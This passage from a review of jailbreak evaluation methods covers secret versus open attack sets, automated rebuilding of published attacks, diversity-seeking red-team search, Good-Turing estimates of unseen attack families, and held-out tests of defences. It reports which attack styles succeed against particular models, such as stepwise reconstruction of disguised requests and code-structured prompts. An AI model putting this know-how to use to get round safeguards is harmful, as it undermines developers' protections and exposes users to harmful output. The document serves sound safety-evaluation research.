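The results by category are also averages over all eight models. MLCommons is withholding each model's results by category until it can add margins of error. This is reasonable given how many mistakes the judge makes, but it removes much of the benefit of reporting by family. A buyer can learn that role-play works well against these models on average, but not whether it works against the one they want to use.

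### Secret and open attack sets

MLCommons keeps its attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, while JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to release them openly. Developers can also raise a model's score without making it much safer by tuning it to satisfy an open judge. BenchRisk, an assessment of benchmarks cited by Maple and colleagues, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

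MLCommons keeps secret which twelve attacks are in its test, but all of them come from published or publicly shared work, and its seeds are public too. A developer could train on all the public attacks and seeds without knowing which ones the test uses. Secrecy will also be harder to maintain if MLCommons adds closed commercial models, because it would have to send its prompts to the developers' servers. This is one reason version 1.0 tests only open-weight models.

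Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. MLCommons noticed only after running the tests that Qwen 2.5 7B had been used to help write prompts for one of the attacks it was tested against. MLCommons disclosed the overlap, but readers couldn't have found it from the published material. One of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed the attack code.

A benchmark could use both public and private test sets. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark for plain requests, already has a public practice set and a private official one. If MLCommons did the same for attacks, researchers could check the public set, and a model that did much better on it than on the private set would probably have been trained for the test. The two sets would need to be equally difficult, which MLCommons could check by testing models released before either set existed.

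### Turning papers into tests

Even with a taxonomy, someone has to turn each new attack paper into working code to keep a benchmark up to date. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this. One AI agent reads the attack paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and sends back corrections. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones and compares its success rate with the one reported in the attack paper.

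Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the paper's text alone. The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The system made an extra attempt to repair attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published rates, but not those that exceeded them. Without those repairs, the average would still have been close, at between one and two points below the published rates.

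Attacks rebuilt with the original code averaged about 2 percentage points above their published success rates, while attacks rebuilt from the paper's text alone averaged about 4.5 points below. In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, largely because papers omit details such as retry rules. A benchmark that relies on papers alone may therefore underestimate some attacks.

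Rebuilding took 28 minutes per attack on average, whereas adding an attack by hand can leave it out of tests for weeks or months after publication. Someone still has to choose the papers, and the system can't help with unpublished attacks. It also handles only text attacks that don't need access to a model's internals, and all 30 attacks aim at harmful output. It includes five multi-turn attacks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could also make published attacks easier to misuse.

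They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge. On GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded about 9% of the time on average, and half of them never succeeded. But Mousetrap, which makes the model reconstruct a disguised request in steps, succeeded 82% of the time. Only five of the 30 attacks succeeded at least 20% of the time, so a tester who picked five attacks at random would have had a 37% chance of choosing none of those five.

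GPT-5.1 was instead vulnerable to attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as code. These attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. A small set of attacks chosen because they work on one model could therefore be a poor test of another.

### Searching for attacks that differ

A search program rewarded only for success tends to find one weakness and keep exploiting it. Quality-diversity search also rewards variety. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, was the first to apply it to language models, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). Rainbow Teaming looks for attacks across many risks and styles, while PAIR and TAP look for a way to get one request answered.

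Rainbow Teaming uses a grid that pairs each risk category with each attack style. It takes a prompt from the grid, alters it to suit a chosen cell, and tests it on the target model. The new prompt replaces the one in that cell if it works better. After many rounds, the grid holds the best prompt found for each combination, such as fraud with role-play or hate with misspelling.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell, which discards other good attacks of the same kind. *T-MAP* (2026) applies a similar grid to agents in five environments. It filled more of the grid and had a higher success rate than every method it was compared with. One of those methods also filled many cells, but mostly with attacks that only partly succeeded, so a count of filled cells can make weak results look broad. *T-MAP* also warns that filling the grid doesn't prove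 the attacks are diverse, and separately compares their wording, meaning and the actions they cause.

A grid search can fill only the cells that its designers named. Suppose a grid has ten attack styles, and none of them is a fake system log. If the program writes a fake log, it has to file the prompt under another style, such as role-play, and will delete it if the role-play prompt already there works better. The final grid may be full and still not include the new technique.

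*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by dropping the grid and grouping prompts by how similar their text is, so new groups can form without anyone naming them first. But two role-play prompts that share a mechanism could end up in separate groups because their stories differ, so someone would still have to read the prompts to find out whether a new group is a new kind of attack.

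### JailBound's 169 conditions

Another way to define the space is to combine several lists. Wu and colleagues treat each combination of JailBound's three labels (risk category, application domain and attack type) as a separate condition. They evaluate a fixed set of 169 conditions from a larger taxonomy and normally test one sampled attack for each. The whole collection contains 26,554 attacks.

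This makes some gaps easier to see, such as when a benchmark includes both persuasion and cybercrime but never uses persuasion to ask for help with cybercrime. However, the 169 conditions use only nine attack types, while HarmBench has 18 methods, many of which are search procedures.

One of the nine types covers attacks that combine techniques. On Qwen2.5-14B, these hybrid attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time before any further search, while the six other types with published results ranged from 16.7% to 31.6%. This fits the evidence that combinations can be stronger than single techniques, but the samples are small. The 169 attacks average about 19 per type, and with so few, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 20% to 60% if the true success rate were 40%.

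Wu and colleagues also measure breadth, the share of risk categories in which at least one attack succeeded. Among the smaller models, OpenChat had the highest average success rate, at 67.6%, but attacks succeeded in only 39.4% of its risk categories. Zephyr had a lower average, 44.8%, but attacks succeeded in 83.5% of its categories. If both of OpenChat's figures come from the same attacks, the successful ones, about two thirds of the total, must all have belonged to about two fifths of the categories. In that case, the attacks were spread very unevenly across categories, and the average is weak evidence about the remaining ones.

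### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose a company logs 200 successful attacks and labels each one with its technique, and 12 techniques appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate uses those 12 to predict how often something new will turn up:

Chance that the next attack is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all observations = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This works because 12 of the 200 attacks in the log use a technique that no other entry uses. If one attack were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 200 chance that its technique would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

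The 6% is an estimate of the share of future successful attacks that will use a technique missing from the log, or about three of the next 50. It doesn't show how many such techniques exist, which could be five or five hundred.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the size of the error. With N observations, the estimate is within the following distance of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ:

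1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 200 attacks and 95% confidence, the worst-case margin of error is about 36 percentage points, so the true value is only guaranteed to lie between 0% and 42%. The error is usually much smaller, but to guarantee a margin of 5 points, a company would need to log more than 10,000 successful attacks.

The estimate also depends on how the company labels the attacks. If it sorted the same 200 attacks into four broad families, every family might contain more than one attack, and the estimate would be zero. If its staff used different names for the same technique, some attacks would wrongly appear to be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be too high. This could easily happen, since researchers have used 29 names for GCG.

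A more serious problem is that attackers' behaviour violates Good-Turing's assumption that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Attackers copy one another, so a single discovery might account for 50 entries in the log. They also respond to defences. Suppose 120 of the 200 attacks used role-play, and the company then introduces a classifier that blocks it. The people who relied on role-play will try other things, and the share of new techniques could rise far above 6%. We can't predict this from the old log, because it records what people did when role-play still worked.

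The way a company collects attacks can also distort the estimate. If a bounty programme pays only for new techniques, people have no reason to submit repeats. Nearly every technique in its records will then appear only once, and the estimate will be close to 100% even if ordinary attackers rarely try anything new.

These estimates are better established in software testing. Fuzzing tests a program on many generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how Good-Turing can estimate the remaining risk after a fuzzing campaign has found no vulnerabilities. In research on language models, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good-Turing that also counts items seen two or more times to estimate how much knowledge a model has that hasn't yet appeared in its output. Feng and colleagues' jailbreak method predicts what more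 tries of a known attack would achieve, not how many unknown attacks exist. Nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing estimate for unseen families of jailbreak.

A red team could come closer to meeting the assumption by running one unchanging search program against one unchanging model, but the estimate would then apply only to what that program can find. The same limit applies when testers treat a falling discovery rate as a sign that they have found nearly everything. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs a model's weaknesses. Its discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after one round of repair, which the paper takes as confirmation that the repair was comprehensive. The drop is good evidence that the repair worked against that search. A different search might still find much more, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they broke defences that had done well in their developers'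 own tests.

### Holding families back

Testers can also withhold some attack families while a defence's builders train and tune it, then use those families as unseen attacks. In a leave-one-family-out test, they train the defence on every family except one, test it on that one, and repeat until they have left out each family once.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this method to a detector of attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks from each of four held-out families and flagged no harmless prompts. But these "families" are sources of attacks, and three are named after particular attack programs. Different programs can produce similar prompts, especially when they all target the same hidden text. The result shows that the detector can handle attacks from a new source, but it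 is weaker evidence that the detector could handle attacks that use a new mechanism.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a harder test of a defence that adjusts some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to one another. When its only harmful training examples were plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings to the training raised the average only to 96.58%. A defence can therefore resist some attack families without being trained on examples of them, although an average this high could still hide one family that works well.

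Both studies report averages over fixed attacks. An attacker can try several and keep the best, and *Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows how much that matters. The attacks in this study are strings that make a model get a question wrong when it would otherwise have answered correctly. For each question, the simulated attacker could choose the most successful of several held-out strings:

| Defence | One string | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of all 34 |
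|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning plus a filter that cleans the input | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| A different training set | 5.2% | 15.4% | 26.4% | 57.1% |

The defence in the last row looks more than twice as good as the filter with one string per question, but does slightly worse when all 34 are available. The strings aren't jailbreaks, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the same reversal could happen with any defence that has a few weak spots.

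A more demanding test would hold back a whole mechanism, such as every form of encoding, and let the attacker choose or adapt attacks within it. Testers would also need new held-out families from time to time, because a family no longer tests unseen attacks once a developer has adjusted the defence in response to its result.
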